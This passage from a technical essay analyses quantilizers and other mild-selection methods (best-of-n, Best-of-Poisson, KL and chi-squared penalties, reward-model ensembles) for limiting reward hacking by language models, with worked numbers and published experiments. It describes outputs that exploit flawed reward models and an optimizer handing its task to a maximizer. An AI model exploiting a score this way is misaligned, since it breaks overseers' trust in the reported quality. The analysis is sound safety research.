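A quantilizer can therefore still select common, mild failures. Suppose 95% of a model's answers about chest pain advise the user to see a doctor, and the reward model penalizes this advice as repetitive. The top 1% can then come entirely from the 5% of answers without the advice. Every selected answer would lack something valuable, even though the bound still holds.

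*Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Human behaviour is one candidate, since its risks are at least familiar. The uniform distribution is much harder to trust, because most possible actions or programs have never been tried. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* uses this distribution in its analysis of quantilizers. A current language model lies in between. It learned from human text, but developers have usually trained it further against reward models, so some outputs that exploit those models may already be fairly common.

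The base distribution must also contain good outputs, because the cap applies to them too. With q = 0.01, an answer that the base model writes once in a billion attempts appears at most once in ten million. A quantilizer cannot make a discovery likely unless the base model already makes it about once in every 1/q attempts. Defenders of quantilizers can reply that many useful tasks need only the better end of ordinary work. A coding assistant that always matched the top 1% of its own attempts would do much better than its current average. But the cap would still limit success on tasks that nobody knows how to do.

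Even with a trustworthy base distribution, the cutoff has to fall in the right place. Suppose one output in 1,000 is excellent, one in 100,000 exploits the score and ranks even higher, and all the rest are ordinary:

| Procedure | Excellent | Exploits the score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.001 | 99% | 1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.00001 | 0% | 100% |
| Best of 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
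| Best of 100,000 | 37% | 63% |

A cutoff of 0.1 wastes most of the available benefit, and a cutoff of 0.00001 leaves only exploits. If exploits were instead a hundred times as common as excellent outputs, no value of q would help, because at most about 1% of the outputs would be excellent at any cutoff. The operator would need a better score.

#### Handing the task to a maximizer

*Satisficing*, an older proposal for mild optimization, means accepting any action whose expected score passes a threshold. Critics object that a satisficer might build another system that maximizes the score, since that would be an effective way to pass. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will rarely do this if building a maximizer is rare in the base distribution. If people would build one once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most once in 10,000.

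The reply is weaker for a system that writes software, because programmers write optimization code all the time. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep its method when it improves itself or builds new agents. The guarantee covers only the probability of the output, not what the output goes on to do.

### Repeated choices

The bound applies to one choice. If a system makes T choices and quantilizes each separately, a particular sequence can become up to $(1/q)^T$ times as likely. For example, if a system writes a ten-sentence answer by choosing each sentence from the top 10%, a specific combination of sentences can become ten billion times as likely. A dangerous combination with a base probability of one in a trillion can then rise to as much as 1 in 100. The same compounding makes evolutionary program search much stronger than best-of-n.

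If each of the ten sentences does harm independently of the others, the total harm is the sum of the ten individual harms. Each rises at most tenfold on average, so the total does too. Compounding matters when the harm comes from the combination, as in a harmful program whose individual lines are harmless, or a series of small trades that together move a market.

The remedy is to quantilize the whole sequence at once, by generating complete answers and choosing among the top fraction. This restores the factor 1/q but gives up some of the score. Take two independent choices, each with a score spread evenly between 0 and 1:

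| Method | Average total score | Largest increase in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of each choice separately | 1.90 | 100-fold |
| Top 10% of pairs | 1.70 | 10-fold |
| Top 1% of pairs | 1.91 | 100-fold |

At the same hundredfold limit, choosing among pairs does slightly better than choosing separately, as the optimality theorem implies. The separate method looked better at q = 0.1 only because its actual limit was ten times looser.

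Joint selection is easy for a written answer, but the operator of a system that acts over months in a changing environment cannot draw a thousand complete histories and pick one of the best ten. The operator would need a model of the environment to simulate them, and selection would then exploit errors in that model as well as errors in the score.

### Hidden effects that can be good as well as bad

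Taylor's guarantee assumes that whatever the score leaves out can only lower an action's true value. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, drops that assumption. He writes the true value as the proxy score plus a hidden part, and assumes only that the hidden part averages at least −k over the base distribution, which comes from human demonstrations. The idea is that a teacher may forget to mention a requirement but will usually satisfy it when demonstrating the task.

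Suppose the hidden part can never exceed some limit c. Then c minus the hidden part is never negative, so it can play the role of the cost in Taylor's bound. Its base average is at most c + k, and after selection it is at most (c + k)/q. The hidden part therefore averages at least

$$c - \frac{c+k}{q}.$$

With k = 1 and q = 0.01, the guarantee is −100 if c = 0, which is Taylor's case, and −1,090 if c = 10. Allowing moderate hidden benefits makes the guarantee about eleven times worse because the base distribution may contain large harms offset by large benefits, and selection can keep the harms and drop the benefits. MIRI's summary lists this as a known weakness of quantilizers, which behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

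Carey proves which method has the best worst-case result under three assumptions about the hidden part:

| Hidden part of the true value | Method with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|
| At most c, but possibly very bad | A quantilizer | its average score + c − (c + k)/q |
| At least −c, but possibly very good | Taking the highest score, or not selecting | highest score − c, or base average score − k |
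| No limit in either direction | Not selecting | base average score − k |

In the second case, no choice can lose more than c, so an operator who selects at all might as well take the highest score. In the third, any selection can cause an arbitrarily large loss. Suppose the hidden part is −1,000,000 for the better-scoring half of the candidates and +1,000,000 for the other half. It averages zero in the base distribution, but even choosing from the top half always incurs a hidden loss of 1,000,000.

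These guarantees hold even for the worst possible hidden part, and hidden effects in real tasks are rarely that bad. Carey suggests that quantilizers may be useful well outside the case where the theorem applies. The first assumption also seems reasonable for many narrow tasks. A translation can get a dose disastrously wrong, but it can hardly be far better than its score indicates. The third assumption is more realistic for a system that makes open-ended decisions with effects that spread for years, and under that assumption imitation is the best choice in theory.

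### Setting q

The bound also gives a rule for choosing q. *Embedded Agency* supposes that the operator knows a limit on how much the score overrates candidates on average in the base distribution. If that limit is 0.05 points, then in the worst case all the overrating falls on the top fraction q, where it averages 0.05/q. An operator who can tolerate an average error of 0.5 points should therefore set q to 0.1.

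The trouble is that q is a dial which appears to improve the system whenever somebody turns it down. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a hidden cost averages 0.005 in the base distribution. The average score is 1 − q/2, and the guaranteed average true value is

$$1 - \frac{q}{2} - \frac{0.005}{q}.$$

| q | Average score | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.495 |
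| 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.495 |

The best setting for q is 0.1. Lowering it to 0.01 raises the score the operator sees, but the guarantee drops back to what it was without any selection. *Embedded Agency* warns that performance may seem to improve in this way until the system fails, possibly without notice. A company whose competitors use a smaller q would be under pressure to lower its own.

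In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), Jeremy Gillen proposed calculating q from a *generalization bound* instead of having the operator choose it. Such a bound is an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new examples from the same distribution as its training data. As the score becomes more accurate, the bound tightens and the system may select more strongly. One commenter objected that this limits the damage without eliminating it, and that people would still be tempted to optimize a little more. The reply conceded that the method still slightly favours overrated policies, but argued that this error should stay constant as the score improves. It also expressed hope that people would be less inclined to tamper with a value derived from theory than with one set by hand.

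This rule is better than guessing, but a loose bound would give a q close to 1 and so almost no selection. The rule also gives only weak guarantees about disasters that are absent from the data. If experts check 3,000 random base outputs and find no disasters, they can be 95% confident that the base rate is below about 1 in 1,000. With best-of-100, that guarantees only a risk below about 1 in 10. To guarantee a risk below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, they would have to check about three million outputs and find no disasters.

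## Mild selection put to the test

An operator who distrusts a score can select less strongly on it or try to correct it. Researchers have tried both with language models. Soft best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson, KL penalties and chi-squared penalties limit the selection pressure. Ensembles of reward models and a method called caution change the score, then select the highest-scoring output as usual. All of these methods except plain averaging over an ensemble have a setting that someone must choose, and the right choice usually depends on how the reward model fails.

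### Choosing less greedily

*Soft best-of-n* draws n candidates, scores them as usual, and picks one at random, with candidate i's probability proportional to $e^{\lambda S_i}$, where $S_i$ is its proxy score. All candidates are equally likely to be picked when λ = 0, and the top scorer is almost always picked when λ is very large. With λ = 2, a candidate that scores one point more than another is about seven times as likely to be picked.

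If λ stays fixed while n grows, the output distribution approaches the ideal solution of KL-penalized training with β = 1/λ. If scores have an upper limit, extra draws eventually stop adding selection pressure. For example, if an operator replaces each score with its quantile and sets λ = 10, no candidate becomes more than about ten times as likely as in the base distribution, even with unlimited draws.

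Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied this method and added one of their own, *Best-of-Poisson*. It draws a random number of candidates, one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and returns the best. The density of the winner's quantile u is

$$(\mu u + 1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)},$$

which is highest at u = 1, where it equals μ + 1. No candidate therefore becomes more likely by a factor greater than the average number of draws. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that, when scores are quantiles, the method uses at most 0.007 nats more than the KL-penalized ideal with the same average score.

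However, best-of-Poisson is hardly milder than best-of-n. With 16 draws on average, its winners have an average quantile of 0.938 at a KL divergence of 1.78 nats, and best-of-n reaches the same quantile at practically the same divergence. The advantage of best-of-Poisson is that an operator can approximate KL-penalized models of many strengths by changing μ, without training each one.

#### One turning point or several

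Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, as selection pressure increases under best-of-n or Best-of-Poisson, true value either moves in one direction throughout or reverses direction exactly once. This allows four patterns, the same four that Yano and colleagues derived for right and wrong answers.

The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true value, which is too broad. Suppose that true value is 0 for candidates in the lower half by proxy score, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. The average true value under best-of-n is then 0.49 with one draw, 0.90 with ten, 0.06 with 500 and almost 1 with 100,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The conclusion holds for best-of-n if true value rises to a single peak and then falls as the proxy score increases. That pattern is plausible for many reward models, but an operator would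 have to check it.

The theorem matters because a curve with one peak is easy to optimize. *HedgeTune*, the tuning method in the same paper, converts proxy scores to quantiles and looks for the setting at which a little more selection neither raises nor lowers the average true value. For best-of-n, this means solving

$$\int_0^1 v(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0,$$

where v(u) is the average true value of candidates at quantile u. The factor 1 + n log u is positive above the quantile $e^{-1/n}$ and negative below it. At n = 100, the dividing line is the 99th percentile, so a slightly larger n shifts probability from candidates below that percentile to candidates above it. The best n is where the gain and the loss in true value balance. With a more complicated curve, a solution could also be a low point or a minor peak.

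HedgeTune needs true scores for a sample of answers. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them once, from a language-model judge or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. The operator would then also be tuning to the judge's errors. The high end of the curve matters most, so the operator should deliberately grade high-scoring answers. Yano and colleagues' stopping rule needs no grading, but it recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to overoptimization.

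#### Two experiments with softer choices

In the first experiment, the researchers designed the proxy's flaw themselves. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 60,000 answers to a single prompt, and a reward model gave each one a proxy score. The researchers set true value equal to the proxy score, except among the top scorers, where they made it fall as the proxy score rose. Even when the flaw affected only the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more true value than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 draws onwards. This result shows what the method can do when the operator knows the flaw exactly.

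The second experiment, which was closer to practice, used 1,000 prompts with 12,600 answers each, a gold reward model trained on human preferences, and small proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 of the gold model's comparisons. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong. Where overoptimization appeared, a well-chosen λ let soft best-of-n reach the peak gold score without the later decline, and a well-chosen n or μ did the same for the other two methods. Where the proxy conflicted with the gold score throughout, the best λ was zero, meaning no selection.

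Softer selection therefore prevented the decline, but so did stopping best-of-n at the right n. The second result also shows that if higher scores are associated with worse answers from the start, any method that only reduces selection pressure can at best turn selection off.

### A KL penalty as early stopping

The KL penalty that developers add when they train against a reward model is also a form of mild selection. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as a way to stabilize training when the reward model is noisy or wrong.

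*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* tested the KL penalty by repeating the same training with penalties of different strengths. The gold score depended only on the model's KL divergence from its starting point. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, so it affected the gold score much as stopping sooner would. At a given divergence, the penalized models had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores.

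If that result is general, a KL penalty can keep a model from going past the peak but cannot raise the peak. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Their training algorithm also discourages large changes from one step to the next. This seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did, and they could not explain why. The experiment used reinforcement learning, so it is only indirect evidence about reranking.

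### Penalizing large increases in probability

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study how much true value best-of-n can lose because of errors in the reward model. They measure those errors by ε, the root-mean-square difference between proxy score and true value over the base distribution. They measure the loss as *regret*, which is how far the average true value of best-of-n's outputs falls below that of a better policy chosen for comparison.

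A short calculation shows why the number of draws matters. For any selection procedure that turns the base distribution Q into P, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$E_P|S-V| \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\sqrt{E_P\!\left[\frac{P}{Q}\right]},$$

where S is the proxy score and V the true value. The quantity under the root is the average factor by which selection has raised the probability of the answers it returns. For best-of-n this is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. On a scale from 0 to 1, a reward model with ε = 0.01 looks excellent. Yet the average error of the selected answers can be as high as 0.07 with 100 draws and 0.71 with 10,000.

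Such losses can occur, for example, with a reward model that is exact except for one base answer in 10,000, which is worthless but gets the top score of 1. Its ε is 0.01. Best-of-100 returns a worthless answer 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 does so 63% of the time. More generally, Huang and colleagues prove that for every n above a small constant, there is a problem on which best-of-n has a regret of at least about ε√n, ignoring logarithms. This is a worst-case result, and the problem can differ for each n, so it does not imply that a particular system's regret keeps growing with n.

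Choosing n well helps but, in the worst case, does not remove the disadvantage. The lowest regret any method can achieve is proportional to ε, whereas the regret of a perfectly tuned best-of-n shrinks only like $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. Making the reward model's errors ten times smaller then reduces the regret of best-of-n by a factor of 4.6 instead of 10. This happens because the large n needed to find good answers also makes best-of-n more likely to select rare answers with large errors.

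#### The pessimistic rule

Huang and colleagues separate the two jobs by penalizing the *chi-squared divergence*,

$$\tfrac12\left(E_P\!\left[\frac{P}{Q}\right]-1\right).$$

Chi-squared divergence depends on the factors by which answers' probabilities change, whereas KL divergence depends on the logarithms of those factors. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, where a model gives an answer scoring above 1,000 once in a hundred tries, the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 50,000.

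The distribution that maximizes the average score minus β times this penalty is

$$P(y) = Q(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{S(y)-t}{\beta}\right),$$

with the cutoff t chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Answers below the cutoff are impossible. Above it, the factor rises in a straight line with the score. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02, the cutoff is 0.8. An answer that scores 0.9 becomes five times as likely and one that scores 1 becomes ten times as likely.

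The algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw N candidates, score them, and calculate the cutoff from their scores.
2. Go through a set of draws, accepting each with a probability proportional to its factor.
3. Return the first one accepted.

With evenly spread scores, it is possible to compare this rule with the others when each may raise a probability at most tenfold:

| Rule | Setting | Average quantile | KL divergence in nats |
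|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 10 | 0.909 | 1.40 |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ = 9 | 0.901 | 1.32 |
| Soft best-of-n, many draws | λ = 10 | 0.900 | 1.30 |
| Chi-squared penalty | β = 0.02 | 0.933 | 1.80 |
| Quantilizer | q = 0.1 | 0.950 | 2.30 |

The chi-squared rule falls between best-of-n and the quantilizer. Adding draws raises the cap in the first two rows but not in the last three.

Huang and colleagues guarantee that, for any fixed β, regret stays below a certain level however large N becomes. They call the method "scaling-monotonic", but acknowledge that results can still get worse as N grows if they start out better than the guaranteed level. The best β gives a regret proportional to ε, which matches the theoretical optimum up to a constant. An operator seldom knows ε or the comparison policy's *coverage*, both of which are needed to calculate the best β. Coverage is the average factor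 by which the comparison policy makes its own answers more likely than the base distribution does.

#### Tests on questions with right answers

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and mathematics and chemistry questions from a general test (MMLU). For one language model, Phi-3-Mini, they report the percentage change in accuracy over the base model with four reward models. Best-of-n used 8,192 draws. The table shows the weakest and the strongest of the four on each test, judged by the results with best-of-n:

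| Test | Weakest: best-of-n | Weakest: pessimistic rule | Strongest: best-of-n | Strongest: pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| MMLU | −5.6 | −0.7 | +25.4 | +24.5 |
| MATH | +3.3 | +3.4 | +41.7 | +41.5 |

The pessimistic rule did better than best-of-n in eight of the twelve combinations of test and reward model, but the margins of error overlap in all but one, GSM8K with the weakest reward model. The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule, because the researchers used the best β for each combination but made best-of-n use 8,192 draws even where fewer would have worked better. The rule is therefore most useful as a safeguard for operators who have a poor reward model and don't know when to stop drawing.

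Huang and colleagues suspect that the tests understate the method's advantage. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, the ideal policy chooses at random among the right ones, raising all their probabilities by the same factor. Their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal in that case. They expect a clearer difference when researchers grade the quality of a proof as well as its final answer.

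### Average value or win rate

In a second theoretical paper, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n. They prove that it is optimal up to a logarithmic factor when n is well chosen. Adam Block co-wrote both papers, and their theorems do not contradict each other because they use different measures of success.

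Sriraman and Block use the *win rate*, the probability that the returned answer is better than a random answer from the base distribution, with ties counting as half. They measure the reward model's error by how often it ranks two random base answers in the wrong order. They argue for these measures on the grounds that developers train most reward models on comparisons and nobody observes a numerical true value for an essay or a conversation. Also, multiplying every score by ten doesn't change which answer best-of-n picks, but it does change the squared error that Huang and colleagues use.

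The choice of measure determines how much a rare, extreme answer counts. Suppose one procedure returns an answer at the 99th percentile of true value 98% of the time and a disastrous answer 2% of the time, while another always returns an answer at the 90th percentile. The first has a win rate of 97% and the second 90%. If true values are otherwise normally distributed and a disastrous answer is 1,000 standard deviations below the mean, the first procedure's average true value is about 18 standard deviations below the mean and the second's is 1.3 above it. Sriraman and Block explain the disagreement in the same way. They say the proof that best-of-n is suboptimal relies on rare answers with extreme values, which hardly affect the win rate.

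Win rate is therefore a reasonable measure for a writing assistant whose worst answer wastes a minute. It is a poor one for medical advice or for code that controls equipment. For questions with right and wrong answers, the two measures agree. If the selected answers are right with probability a and base answers with probability p, the win rate is

$$\frac12 + \frac{a-p}{2},$$

so whatever improves one improves the other.

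The guarantee is also weak at realistic error rates. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it allows regret of up to n times the share of pairs that the reward model orders wrongly. If the reward model gets 20% of pairs wrong, this limit exceeds 1, the largest possible regret in win rate, once n passes 5. "Near-optimal" means that no other method could guarantee much better results from the same information.

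#### A quantilizer under another name

Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-n fails when n is too large, and they propose a variant that does not get steadily worse. It draws N candidates and returns one at random from the N/M with the highest scores. This is the sampling form of Taylor's quantilizer with q = 1/M.

The derivation penalizes only the probability that selection adds beyond M times the base probability. The penalty per unit of excess equals the highest possible score, so exceeding the limit never improves the penalized score, and the best policy is a quantilizer, as in Taylor's optimality theorem. With M fixed at 100, increasing N from 1,000 to 100,000 only locates the top 1% more precisely. The regret is at most about M times the reward model's error, plus 1/N, plus whatever the comparison policy gains from answers to which it gives more than M times their base probability.

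The method avoids reward hacking only in the sense that drawing more samples does not keep making the answers worse. An operator who sets M too high gets bad answers from the start. M is as hard to choose as n. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method where steady behaviour at large N isn't required.

Their paper is theoretical, and the main experiments of Khalaf, Huang and their colleagues use other rules, so none of this work directly tests a quantilizer on a language model. Such a test would need only a pool of answers with both proxy and gold scores. With 12,600 answers to a prompt, the average gold score of the 126 answers with the highest proxy scores estimates the result for q = 0.01.

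In the earlier example, half of all answers are correct. Correct answers have scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and incorrect ones have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The best quantilizer for this example would keep about the top third of answers and pick a correct one about two thirds of the time, slightly more often than best-of-n at its peak of 64%. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer would pick a correct answer only 41% of the time, compared with 45% for best-of-100. A quantilizer limits rare disasters, but it can do worse than best-of-n with the same cap when overrated answers are common.

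### Correcting the score

#### Ensembles

The simplest fix is to train several reward models and combine their scores. The operator can take the average or, more cautiously, the lowest score, so that an answer wins only if every model rates it highly. This requires no true scores beyond those in the training data, but the operator must pay to train and run several models.

Averaging reward models reduces only the errors they do not share. In the earlier example with normal true values and errors of variance 1, best-of-100 reaches an average true value of 1.8 with a single reward model. With five models whose errors are independent, it reaches 2.3, close to the 2.5 that a perfect score would give. If the models share half of the error variance, five of them reach only 2.0, and adding more cannot raise the average above 2.05. Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many errors,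 such as a preference for long answers.

Published experiments on ensembles have had cautiously positive results. In 2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reported the finding stated in its title, and another study, by Eisenstein and colleagues, found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

#### Caution

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of atypical answers. They train a small network on ordinary answers from the language model to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. The network predicts less accurately for answers unlike those it was trained on, so its squared error measures how atypical an answer is. The method subtracts a multiple of that error from the proxy score and picks the answer with the highest result. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used the same signal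 with the opposite sign, to reward a system for exploring unfamiliar situations.

Training the network requires prompts and sampled answers but no human labels. The operator still has to choose the weight of the penalty. In the tests, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers per question. OASST scored them, and it was the smallest reward model that Huang and colleagues tested. The network had trained only on GSM8K questions.

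| Test | Selection by | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| | Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| | Both | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | Reward model | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| | Penalty alone | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| | Both | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward model | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| | Penalty alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| | Both | 18.5% | 11.0% |

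On GSM8K, the combined score was 9.6 percentage points more accurate than the reward model at 512 draws, and 3.3 points more accurate when each used its best n. The second figure matters more, because reducing selection pressure alone could at most have brought the reward model back to its own peak. Yu and colleagues advertise a gain of 15.5%, which matches the relative gain of the combined score at its best n over the reward model at 512 draws. They also say that accuracy improves steadily with n, although the table shows it falling 1.5 points from its peak.

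On the two harder tests, the penalty worked better without the reward model, so the best option was to ignore the proxy score and return the most typical answer. On BigBench-Hard, adding the reward model halved the accuracy at 512 draws. The penalty therefore corrected the proxy score on familiar questions, but on the harder tests it helped mostly by replacing that score.

On GSM8K, accuracy at 512 draws stayed between 80% and 81% when the penalty had 60% to 80% of the total weight, but was only 72.5% when it had 20%. The best weight depends on how unreliable the reward model is for the questions being answered, so choosing it still requires some answers of known quality. Larger prediction networks fitted the reward model's representations more closely, but selection with them was slightly less accurate, perhaps because they also predicted unusual answers well.

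One of the paper's examples suggests that part of the gain may come from selecting answers formatted so that the grading program can read them. The reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. Unlike typical answers, that answer also lacked the required format for the final number.

The main comparison also leaves out majority voting, which favours typical answers without needing an extra network. Both majority voting and the penalty rely on typical answers being right more often than unusual ones. This is reasonable for school mathematics, which the base model mostly gets right. But on a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, the correct answer may be atypical, and the penalty could then remove the only correct candidate.
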